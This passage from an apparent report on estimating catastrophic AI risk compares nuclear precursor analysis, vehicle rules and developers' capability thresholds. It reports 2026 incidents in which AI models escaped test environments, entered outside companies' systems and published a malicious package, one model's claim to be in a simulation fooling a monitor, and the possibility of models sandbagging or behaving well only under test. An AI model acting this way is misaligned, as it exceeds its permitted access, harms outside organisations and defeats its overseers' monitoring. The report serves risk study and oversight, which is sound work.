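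How much this disagreement matters depends on the limit. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the specialists' 12% is about 1 in 600 per year and the superforecasters' 2% is about 1 in 3,700. Both exceed an annual limit of 1 in 10,000, but only the specialists' estimate exceeds 1 in 1,000.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median estimate was 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A separate group was asked about the chance of that outcome through people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so at least one of these medians is a poor guide to what researchers believe on reflection.

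Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Researchers can check this for weather or elections, where forecasters answer hundreds of questions. Researchers will soon know whether a $10 billion worm attack occurred in 2026, but one outcome is very little evidence of how well calibrated a forecaster is. If no attack occurred, a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance would score only slightly better than one who gave it 15%.

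Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check, and some have been badly wrong. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' expectations of slower AI progress. It is a weaker reason to distrust their forecasts of catastrophe, because someone can underestimate how capable AI will become and still be right that people will keep it under control.

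### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every calculated probability depends on the reasoning behind it, and the reasoning may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed that this matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. The full probability of a catastrophe is

P = P(sound) × P(catastrophe, if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe, if flawed)

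Suppose an analysis puts the risk at 1 in a billion. The analysis has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is 1 in 1,000. Then

P = 0.999 × 10<sup>-9</sup> + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10<sup>-6</sup>

The risk is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. A more detailed analysis that lowered the calculated figure to 1 in a trillion would hardly change the total unless it also gave better reason to trust the result.

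Experts sometimes base a prediction on a false assumption, which can make it badly wrong even if their arithmetic is correct. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released about two and a half times the expected energy because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

If model error could add a risk of 1 in a million, the model cannot show that a limit of 1 in a billion has been met. That limit is the lower end of Stuart Russell's proposed range for extinction. The same error matters less for a limit of 1 in 10,000, because it adds only a hundredth of that amount. But a 1-in-1,000 chance of error would be remarkably good for a model of AI catastrophe. If the chance of a serious flaw were 10%, and the risk in that case 1%, error alone would contribute a risk of 1 in 1,000, and no calculation from that model could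 show that even the 1-in-10,000 limit had been met.

Those last two figures are guesses, so the correction may be no better founded than the original estimate. But leaving it out means assuming that the analysis can't be wrong. Aircraft manufacturers can partly address this problem because an airliner's service record can expose a bad calculation. For AI catastrophe, the nearest substitute is to update the risk model using data on lesser failures and near misses.

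### What a model is good for when its total is unreliable

SaferAI defends its risk models less for their totals than for what people learn by building them. Once analysts write down a 50% chance that an attacker manages to run malicious code, a security expert can dispute that figure, which isn't possible with a statement that an AI model provides "meaningful" help. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't increase, analysts also know that something in it needs correcting.

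The models may also rank dangers correctly even when their totals are wrong, as WASH-1400 did. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts thought that attackers without AI fail more often at gaining administrator privileges than at spreading through the network. With late-2025 AI, the order was reversed. A company that trusted this result might put more of its budget into separating parts of its network, without knowing whether ransomware causes $100 million or $1 billion of damage a year.

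A ranking stays correct if every estimate is off by the same factor, but it can be wrong if some are off by more than others. In the two scenarios where AI seemed to reduce the damage, for example, part of the reduction came from the simulated experts' narrower ranges. SaferAI has not yet tested its models against real incidents. It has suggested checking whether ransomware attacks per group rise noticeably once AI can solve all of BountyBench, as one of its models predicts. Even if security companies see that rise, they may struggle to attribute it to AI, because attackers' tools and companies' defences will also have changed.

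SaferAI hopes regulators will eventually set limits on expected harm, as nuclear regulators do, but for now it advises against basing decisions directly on its figures. A government could still use the models to decide which defences to strengthen or what to measure next. To enforce a limit, however, it would need an estimate of total expected harm that it could defend if a developer calculated a lower one.

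## Learning a rate from near misses and rare failures

A precursor is a lesser event that shares the first steps of a catastrophe and could have become one. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the reactor survived. Eighteen months later, a valve with the same function stuck open at Three Mile Island, and that reactor partly melted. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) puts the chance that the Davis-Besse event would have damaged the core at 1 in 1,000. With enough such events, an analyst can estimate how often reactors melt down without waiting for meltdowns.

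### How the nuclear method works

The Lewis panel, which criticised the WASH-1400 reactor study in 1978, also recommended that regulators analyse precursors as they appeared, and the NRC began doing so the next year. American plants must report certain failures, and NRC analysts look for those that could have led to severe core damage. They enter these failures into the plant's risk model and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. If a pump was out of order for three months but nothing else went wrong, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over those months.

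An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports, of which 24 needed further analysis and nine were precursors. An inspection revealed a tenth precursor.

To get a rate, the analysts add up the probabilities and divide by reactor-years. Suppose 100 reactors run for a year and have five precursors:

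(0.001 + 0.0006 + 0.0003 + 0.00008 + 0.00002) ÷ 100 = 0.002 ÷ 100 = 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> per reactor-year

That is one core-damage accident in 50,000 reactor-years. If we knew only that no reactor had melted down, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3% per reactor-year, 1,500 times higher.

The analysts account for the chance that a near miss could have ended worse. After a fire at the H. B. Robinson plant in 2010, operators restored cooling to the seals of the reactor's coolant pumps in 13 minutes, at about the point when the seals become much more likely to leak. According to the NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, the analysts still assumed an 80% chance that operators would fail to restore cooling in time.

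### How good the nuclear estimate is

From 2003 to 2012 the precursor rate averaged around 10<sup>-5</sup> per reactor-year, the same order of magnitude as the rate from the plants' risk models. The NRC treats such comparisons as a partial check on those models. But the check is weakened because the probability assigned to each precursor comes from the same kind of model. If the models understate how often operators make mistakes, both rates will be too low.

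Actual meltdowns are a more independent test. The NRC's significant precursors from October 1973 until the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 have probabilities that add up to about 0.9, so one would expect roughly one meltdown, and there was one. A fire at Browns Ferry in 1975 contributes 0.4 of the total, and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978 contributes another 0.3. The match is encouraging, but a single meltdown would not have been very surprising if the right total had been 0.3 or 3. The NRC's programme also began only after the accident.

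Those two events illustrate a general weakness of the method. A few severe near misses determine most of the estimated rate. In the decade to 2024, two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Overlooking either would have distorted the rate far more than overlooking a dozen ordinary ones.

Later discoveries can also change the rate for earlier years. In the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019), about a quarter of the precursors that involved faulty equipment or design, rather than a sudden event, had gone undetected for at least ten years. The NRC therefore uses the rate for order-of-magnitude comparisons. It says a true core-damage frequency is hard to derive from precursors, partly because data on particular kinds of event are sparse and events below the threshold also add some risk.

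### Near-crashes and minor collisions

Road safety researchers use near-crashes, in which a driver has to brake or swerve hard to avoid a collision, to help estimate crash risk. Virginia Tech's 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which filmed drivers for about a year in the early 2000s, recorded 761 near-crashes and 69 crashes, or about 11 near-crashes for every crash. Drivers who had more near-crashes also tended to have more crashes. But most of those crashes were minor, so the study provides little evidence that near-crashes predict deaths.

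Waymo's record allows a test with more severe crashes. The company's human benchmarks imply about one crash with a serious injury or death for every 18 crashes with any injury. Waymo's cars have had about 182 injury crashes, so the human ratio predicts about ten serious ones, but there were about three. The prediction was correctly lower than the number human drivers would have had, but it was still about three times too high. A prediction based on all crashes, however minor, would have been worse, because in the uncorrected figures Waymo's cars appeared to crash more often than human drivers.

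A ratio measured on human drivers was therefore only roughly right for a machine doing the same job on the same streets, and frontier AI has no measured ratio to start from.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models entered outside organisations' real systems, and the company later found a fourth. In each case Anthropic had told a model doing a security exercise that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. One model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran.

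Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

These events look like precursors to a serious cyberattack or a loss of control, so an analyst might try to treat them as the NRC treats reactor faults. The first difficulty is choosing the exposure, meaning the number of runs to divide by. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six of them, or one in about 23,500. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training and many other kinds of test, and found seven such runs in all, or one in about 69 million. The two rates differ by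 a factor of almost 3,000, and which one to use depends on whether the question is about security tests or about nearly everything the models did.

### The missing probability

Even with an agreed unit of exposure, there is no agreed probability that such an incident becomes a catastrophe. Suppose Anthropic's four incidents represent one developer-year. If each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the rate would be 0.4% a year. If each had a 1-in-a-million chance, it would be 0.0004% a year. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) a year would reject the developer in the first case and accept it in the second.

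The NRC can calculate this probability because its models list the safeguards that remained. For an AI incident, an analyst would have to estimate the chance that the model went beyond its task, that nobody stopped it, and that it reached something whose failure could kill people. Anthropic provides some evidence on the first. Its models kept to the exercises they were given, did not coordinate with other models, and did not try to hide what they did.

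One of the models also stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. But when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the incident, it usually continued the attack, and the company concluded that the good outcome may have been lucky. An NRC analyst would treat the model's stopping much like the operators' 13-minute recovery at Robinson, as something that could easily not have happened. Unlike nuclear engineers, who can't rerun an accident from the middle, AI developers could use reruns to estimate how often a model takes the next harmful step. They would still need to model separately what happens in the outside world afterwards, including how quickly people would notice and respond.

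In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. If the first view is right, it is reasonable to assume that properly isolating tests would prevent nearly all such events. If the second is right, isolation would only keep the models from acting on a tendency they still have, and the chance of something worse is higher.

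### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A developer can also look for failures too rare to have appeared in testing. Tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas a popular model answers billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to bridge part of that gap.

A query that a model refuses once may succeed on another attempt, because a model's output is partly random. Each query has an "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A test with no failures can still show that some queries came closer to producing it than others.

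The forecast depends on the most dangerous queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study extremes such as the largest floods or hottest days, suggests that the highest values in a distribution like this often follow a regular pattern. Jones and colleagues transform each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the highest scores against the logarithm of the number of queries. If the pattern holds, the points lie close to a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

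In practice, the exponent of the worst query's probability shrinks by a constant proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10<sup>-6</sup> and the worst of 1,000 has 10<sup>-4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast continues as follows:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
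| 100 | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

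They also tested whether a model would choose answers that gave it more power or kept it running. Each test used different background instructions, such as telling the model to act as a medical or sales assistant. Their forecasts of how often the instructions would lead to a bad choice were typically off by a factor of about 11, while the simpler method's were off by a factor of more than 10,000.

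These are good results for events that had not occurred in the test data, but the largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would require a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend that far, but checking it directly would take an impractical number of queries. They also assumed that real users would ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, but attackers change their questions when the first ones fail.

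The forecasts cover misbehaviour rather than the harm it might cause. In most of the experiments on dangerous substances, the researchers measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, and in the experiments on power-seeking, the model only answered multiple-choice questions. Suppose we knew from a perfect forecast that a model would give 1,000 dangerous answers next year. If one in a million such answers led to a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.001. If one in 1,000 did, it would be one. The method can improve the estimate of how many precursors to expect, but, like the incidents, it doesn't show how often a precursor leads to a catastrophe.

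### Why small failures may give little warning

A precursor rate also depends on people finding the precursors. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI's disclosure. Its first search missed the fourth incident, from January. A developer that searches less thoroughly will report fewer incidents and may seem safer. The law only partly corrects for this. EU rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that nobody has to publish the reports.

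The worst incidents may be especially hard to detect. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the incident it considers most serious, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this claim. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the model's written reasoning was removed. If a few severe events make up most of the risk, as they do for reactors, a monitor that catches many small failures but misses a severe one could produce a very misleading rate.

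Tests can also exaggerate the danger. When Anthropic recreated a security exercise that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. But the company used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour, and it doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use. Some models also correctly concluded that the exercise was a simulation. The 82% is therefore useful for comparing models, but multiplying it by the number of real tasks would not give a believable estimate of the number of attacks.

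The method also assumes that small failures and catastrophes share causes. Anthropic's experience gives this some support, because it had seen milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models. Those failures indicated the kind of problem to expect but not its severity, and Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that behaviour this serious was present.

Some catastrophes may have no visible precursors. A group planning a biological attack would try to conceal its failed attempts. A model that could recognise tests and behave well until it had a chance to escape would have a clean record, and an analyst using the NRC's method would count that record as evidence of safety.

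## Limits on dangerous capabilities and safeguards instead of probabilities

A regulator can restrict a dangerous property, or require a barrier around it, without knowing how often it would lead to harm. For example, under the European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h on urban or rural roads must not hit a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at 5 km/h or less. An inspector can check this on a test track without knowing how many pedestrians human drivers hit.

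### Driving requirements without a crash rate

The regulation also requires the car to avoid hitting a cyclist who crosses in plain view at up to 15 km/h, and a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can. If something hides the pedestrian or cyclist, the car may be unable to stop in time, so it is required only to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

The figures for vehicles that cut in come from the physics of braking. The car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact, at the current speeds, is more than

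v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.15 seconds

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second and 6 is the assumed braking rate in metres per second squared. The car has 0.1 seconds to start braking, and the 0.15 allows for the time its brakes take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the result is 1.64 seconds. If passengers are standing, the regulation assumes much gentler braking, and the figure rises to 3.63 seconds.

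This is not a human standard either, since the regulation assumes that other traffic takes 1.5 seconds, 15 times as long, to react when an automated car turns into its path.

In March 2026 the European Commission added a stricter rule for automated valet parking. A car that parks itself must avoid every collision with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path. This is reasonable for a car limited to 30 km/h but would be impossible to meet on a motorway.

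### Why the rules also limit the remaining risk

Ciuffo and colleagues call this part of the regulation "requirements-based" and separate it from the test of residual risk, for which the suggested example is 10<sup>-7</sup> deaths per hour. A manufacturer has to pass both. The residual-risk test is meant to cover unavoidable collisions and cases where a car can handle every listed scenario but fails in an unusual one.

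Unlike the pedestrian rule, the residual-risk test depends on frequencies. Suppose a car sometimes fails to see a white trailer in low sun. It meets such a trailer once in 10,000 hours, hits it one time in 100, and kills somebody in one of every 100 such crashes:

10<sup>-4</sup> × 10<sup>-2</sup> × 10<sup>-2</sup> = 10<sup>-8</sup> deaths per hour

That is a tenth of the example limit. If the car worked near a freight depot and met such a trailer every 100 hours, the same flaw would cause 10<sup>-6</sup> deaths per hour, ten times the limit. (Ciuffo and colleagues warn that simply adding up such figures for different flaws can mislead, because the failures tend to happen in rare conditions.)

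Engineers first list every situation they can reasonably foresee, however improbable. They consider likelihood only at the second stage, when they estimate how often each situation would occur and how bad it would be, even if they end up calling some implausible.

A frontier AI developer can also list scenarios and test a model against them. But it has no reliable way to carry out the second stage, so it has to rely more on its limits on dangerous abilities than a car developer relies on the pedestrian rule.

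### Building a capability threshold

The developer starts with a scenario, such as a small team with undergraduate training making and releasing a known pathogen. It works out which ability the team lacks and a model could supply, for example expert help when laboratory work goes wrong. Next it chooses an evaluation, which might be a set of troubleshooting questions or a trial with novices. Finally, it sets the result at which a model counts as having the ability, and decides which safeguards must be in place once a model reaches it.

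Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also has two, "High" and "Critical".

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | The model can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon |
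| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without human involvement |

Anthropic's footnotes add detail to the higher threshold. The team would have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, the specialists would number perhaps in the hundreds, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic says it revised this threshold in May 2026 to better match the feared scenario.

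At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions only for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic commits to these protections whatever its competitors do. At the higher threshold, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of use. It also recommends that the whole industry be able to withstand well-resourced attackers at that threshold, but does not promise to meet that standard alone.

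According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's safeguards aim to resist attempts to get around the model's refusals, detect harmful use, and limit some access to vetted users. OpenAI also commits to halting further development at the Critical level until it has sufficient controls.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy set a fairly strict if-then rule. The company could deploy a model if it was far enough below the threshold, or if it had passed the threshold but the required safeguards were in place and a further assessment showed that no stronger ones were needed. In the looser current version, Anthropic says it can't specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe. This lets developers use better tests as they appear,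 but makes it harder for outsiders to say that a threshold has been crossed.

### What a threshold leaves unsaid

A capability threshold doesn't need a probability when a model is clearly below it. If a model can't give a would-be attacker any useful help, it makes little difference whether two groups or 200 try to use it, so the missing catastrophe rate is no obstacle.

Once a model is above the threshold, the developer has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This limits probability but doesn't set a number. A company could reasonably call an increase from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 900 insignificant, but people could disagree about whether an increase to 1 in 500 is significant.

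The threshold also reflects a judgement about probability. Legislators who set a drink-driving limit can use studies of how crash risk rises with blood alcohol, but nobody has equivalent data on how the chance of an attack changes with a model's skill in biology.

Koessler and colleagues point out that the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how skilled they are, and how well society is prepared. Suppose a model raises each group's chance of a successful attack by one percentage point. If two groups try each year, the model adds 0.02 expected successful attacks annually, and if 20 try, it adds 0.2. The model would be on the same side of a capability threshold in both cases.

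In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that developers set thresholds mostly by considering whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. A threshold set this way can be too strict, for example if attackers have no access to the model. Thresholds for different dangers can also allow very different amounts of risk without anyone intending it, so a company may spend heavily on the smaller danger.

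Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds that include a number for how much AI progress speeds up. These are more precise than "meaningful help", but neither company says how likely a catastrophe would be at that speed. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation. If progress normally multiplies a measure of AI development by 9 in a year, doubling its speed would multiply that measure by 81, because two years' progress would happen in one. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement includes making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months.

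### The European code for AI models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice. The Act initially identifies these models by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power a useful first filter because it is easy to measure, but a worse guide to risk than a model's abilities.

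The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) tells developers to set measurable "systemic risk tiers" for each major danger. They must define the tiers by what a model can do, but may add other measures, including estimates of risk. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. Developers must also explain why their use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, include a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable.

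This resembles the EU's approach to residual risk in cars, where the manufacturer also proposes acceptance criteria and has to justify them to an authority. But a car manufacturer can draw on accident data, and it must also meet requirements that the regulator wrote, such as the one about the pedestrian. Under the code, the AI developer chooses the level of ability for each tier. An official who thinks a tier is too lenient can challenge the developer's reasoning, but has no accident rate or fixed test to compare the tier with.

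### Setting the threshold from a tolerable risk

Koessler and colleagues propose reintroducing probability when a developer or regulator chooses the threshold. The developer or regulator would first state a tolerable risk, then use a risk model to find the level of ability at which an AI model without extra safeguards would exceed that risk. After that, the developer would mainly test abilities when deciding whether to release a model.

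Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most 0.001 additional mass-casualty attacks a year, or one per 1,000 years. Two groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and one successful attempt in ten leads to mass casualties. If a model raises each group's chance of success by Δ, the limit is reached when

2 × Δ × 0.1 = 0.001, so Δ = 0.005

The threshold would be the level of ability that raises a group's chance of success by half a percentage point. If there were really 20 groups, the increase would have to be 0.05 points, and if there were one group every five years, it could be 5 points. The uncertainty about attackers remains, but it now affects the choice of threshold instead of each decision to release a model.

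A developer would also struggle to tell when a model had reached a threshold of half a point. Detecting even an increase of 1.3 points would take a laboratory trial of about 12,000 people. The developer would have to rely on cheaper tests and on experts' opinions about what those tests imply for a real attack.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to safeguards. A "key risk indicator" is a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and a "key control indicator" measures how well the safeguards work. The developer sets them in pairs, so that a given level of danger requires a given level of protection. If the developer knows any two of the tolerable risk, the level of danger and the level of protection, it can use the risk model to work out the third.

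In the biological example, the pairs would look like this.

| Increase in each group's chance of success | Additional attacks a year without safeguards | Share of groups that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.001 | None |
| 1 point | 0.002 | 50% |
| 5 points | 0.01 | 90% |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 97.5% |

With 20 groups instead of two, a 5-point increase would require safeguards that stop 99% of them. If the developer couldn't achieve the required protection, Campos and colleagues would have it pause development.

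The control indicator has to account for repeated attempts. If a filter lets through 1% of dangerous requests, a group that can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. The developer would therefore need to know how persistent attackers are and how quickly it bans them, as well as how often the filter fails.

In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on the Cybench hacking puzzles must maintain a particular level of security to keep the annual chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They admit that current methods can't reliably establish such a link. In the meantime, they would accept a limit that describes the harm in words but gives its probability as a number, such as at most a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

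These proposals make the assumptions visible. If a developer says that two groups a year will attempt an attack, a government with secret intelligence can correct the figure, and the threshold changes with it. A threshold of "significant help" can't be corrected this way. But Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lenient, if it has good reason to distrust the estimates or the ability brings large benefits. A company that wanted to release a model could probably find such a reason, so an outsider would need to check it.

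### What developers have published

Developers have published thresholds without defining the tolerable risk that those thresholds are supposed to enforce. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The highest scores for defining a tolerable risk were 22% for Meta, 16% for OpenAI and 13% for xAI.

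Several companies describe the harm they want to prevent but don't say how likely they would allow it to be. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For misuse, xAI's figures are more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. No company combines severity with probability, and none documents a process for choosing its tolerance.

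The safeguards have the same gap. No company scored above 10% for giving measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which attackers get past the model's refusals. None gave a full argument that its safeguards would keep the risk tolerable once a model crossed a threshold.

Companies can also remove thresholds they have published. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. The final framework, published that August, omitted the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes, though this doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4.

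The scores warrant some caution. All the reviewers worked at SaferAI at the time, and they based their criteria on the framework by Campos and colleagues, most of whom are also from SaferAI. SaferAI also helped one of the 12 companies write its framework. The reviewers judged only the commitments in the documents, so a company with good unpublished practices could score badly. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which is no longer current. Other reviewers have ranked the companies differently. Meta scores slightly above Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

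The finding about tolerable risk is more reliable than the ranking, because anyone can check whether the frameworks state a probability. Even a company that copied the best practice of any company on every criterion would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75% on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for analysing and evaluating risk may not exist yet.

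### Are tests of ability more reliable?

Developers have a reasonable defence for setting limits on capabilities instead of probabilities. They can test a model on a set of biology questions and repeat the test the next day, but an estimate of the annual risk of an attack depends on attackers nobody can count. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point when it contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators have failure data. Koessler and colleagues agree that evaluations are significantly less uncertain than risk estimates, and they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

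The case for using capability and safeguard thresholds instead of probabilities is strongest when the aim is to compare models or enforce a rule. Two laboratories that give a model the same test should get similar scores, and a regulator can check whether the developer applied the safeguards it promised. But a reliable score doesn't show that the threshold is set at the right level. If a test measures a model's ability to within 5% but experts disagree by a factor of 100 about how much that ability adds to the risk, the developer still doesn't know whether the threshold keeps the risk tolerable.

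Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about extinction from AI, also doubt the tests themselves. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A model that completes a dangerous task clearly has the ability, but one that fails might still succeed with better instructions or tools, or might be underperforming on purpose. A developer who wants to release a model without extra safeguards has to rely on such failures as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

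This objection is weaker for misuse than for loss of control. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, with enough effort, testers can assess some kinds of misuse, because testers can try the same methods as a likely attacker. Campos and colleagues recommend that testers do this repeatedly as training progresses and at fixed intervals after release. A developer can also set its trigger well below the dangerous level, although this would restrict some harmless models.

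Loss of control has no older risk to compare with, so a limit on ability is attractive at first. If a model can't carry out serious sabotage unnoticed, its developer doesn't have to estimate how often it would try. Anthropic expects early safety arguments to rely heavily on such limitations. Once a model has the ability, the developer needs evidence that the model won't use it or that monitoring would stop the sabotage. Anthropic acknowledges that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

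Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for this kind of risk exploratory and gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Campos and colleagues would require positive evidence that a model with dangerous abilities is safe, but in early 2025 they knew of no method that could provide such evidence with high confidence for a large language model.
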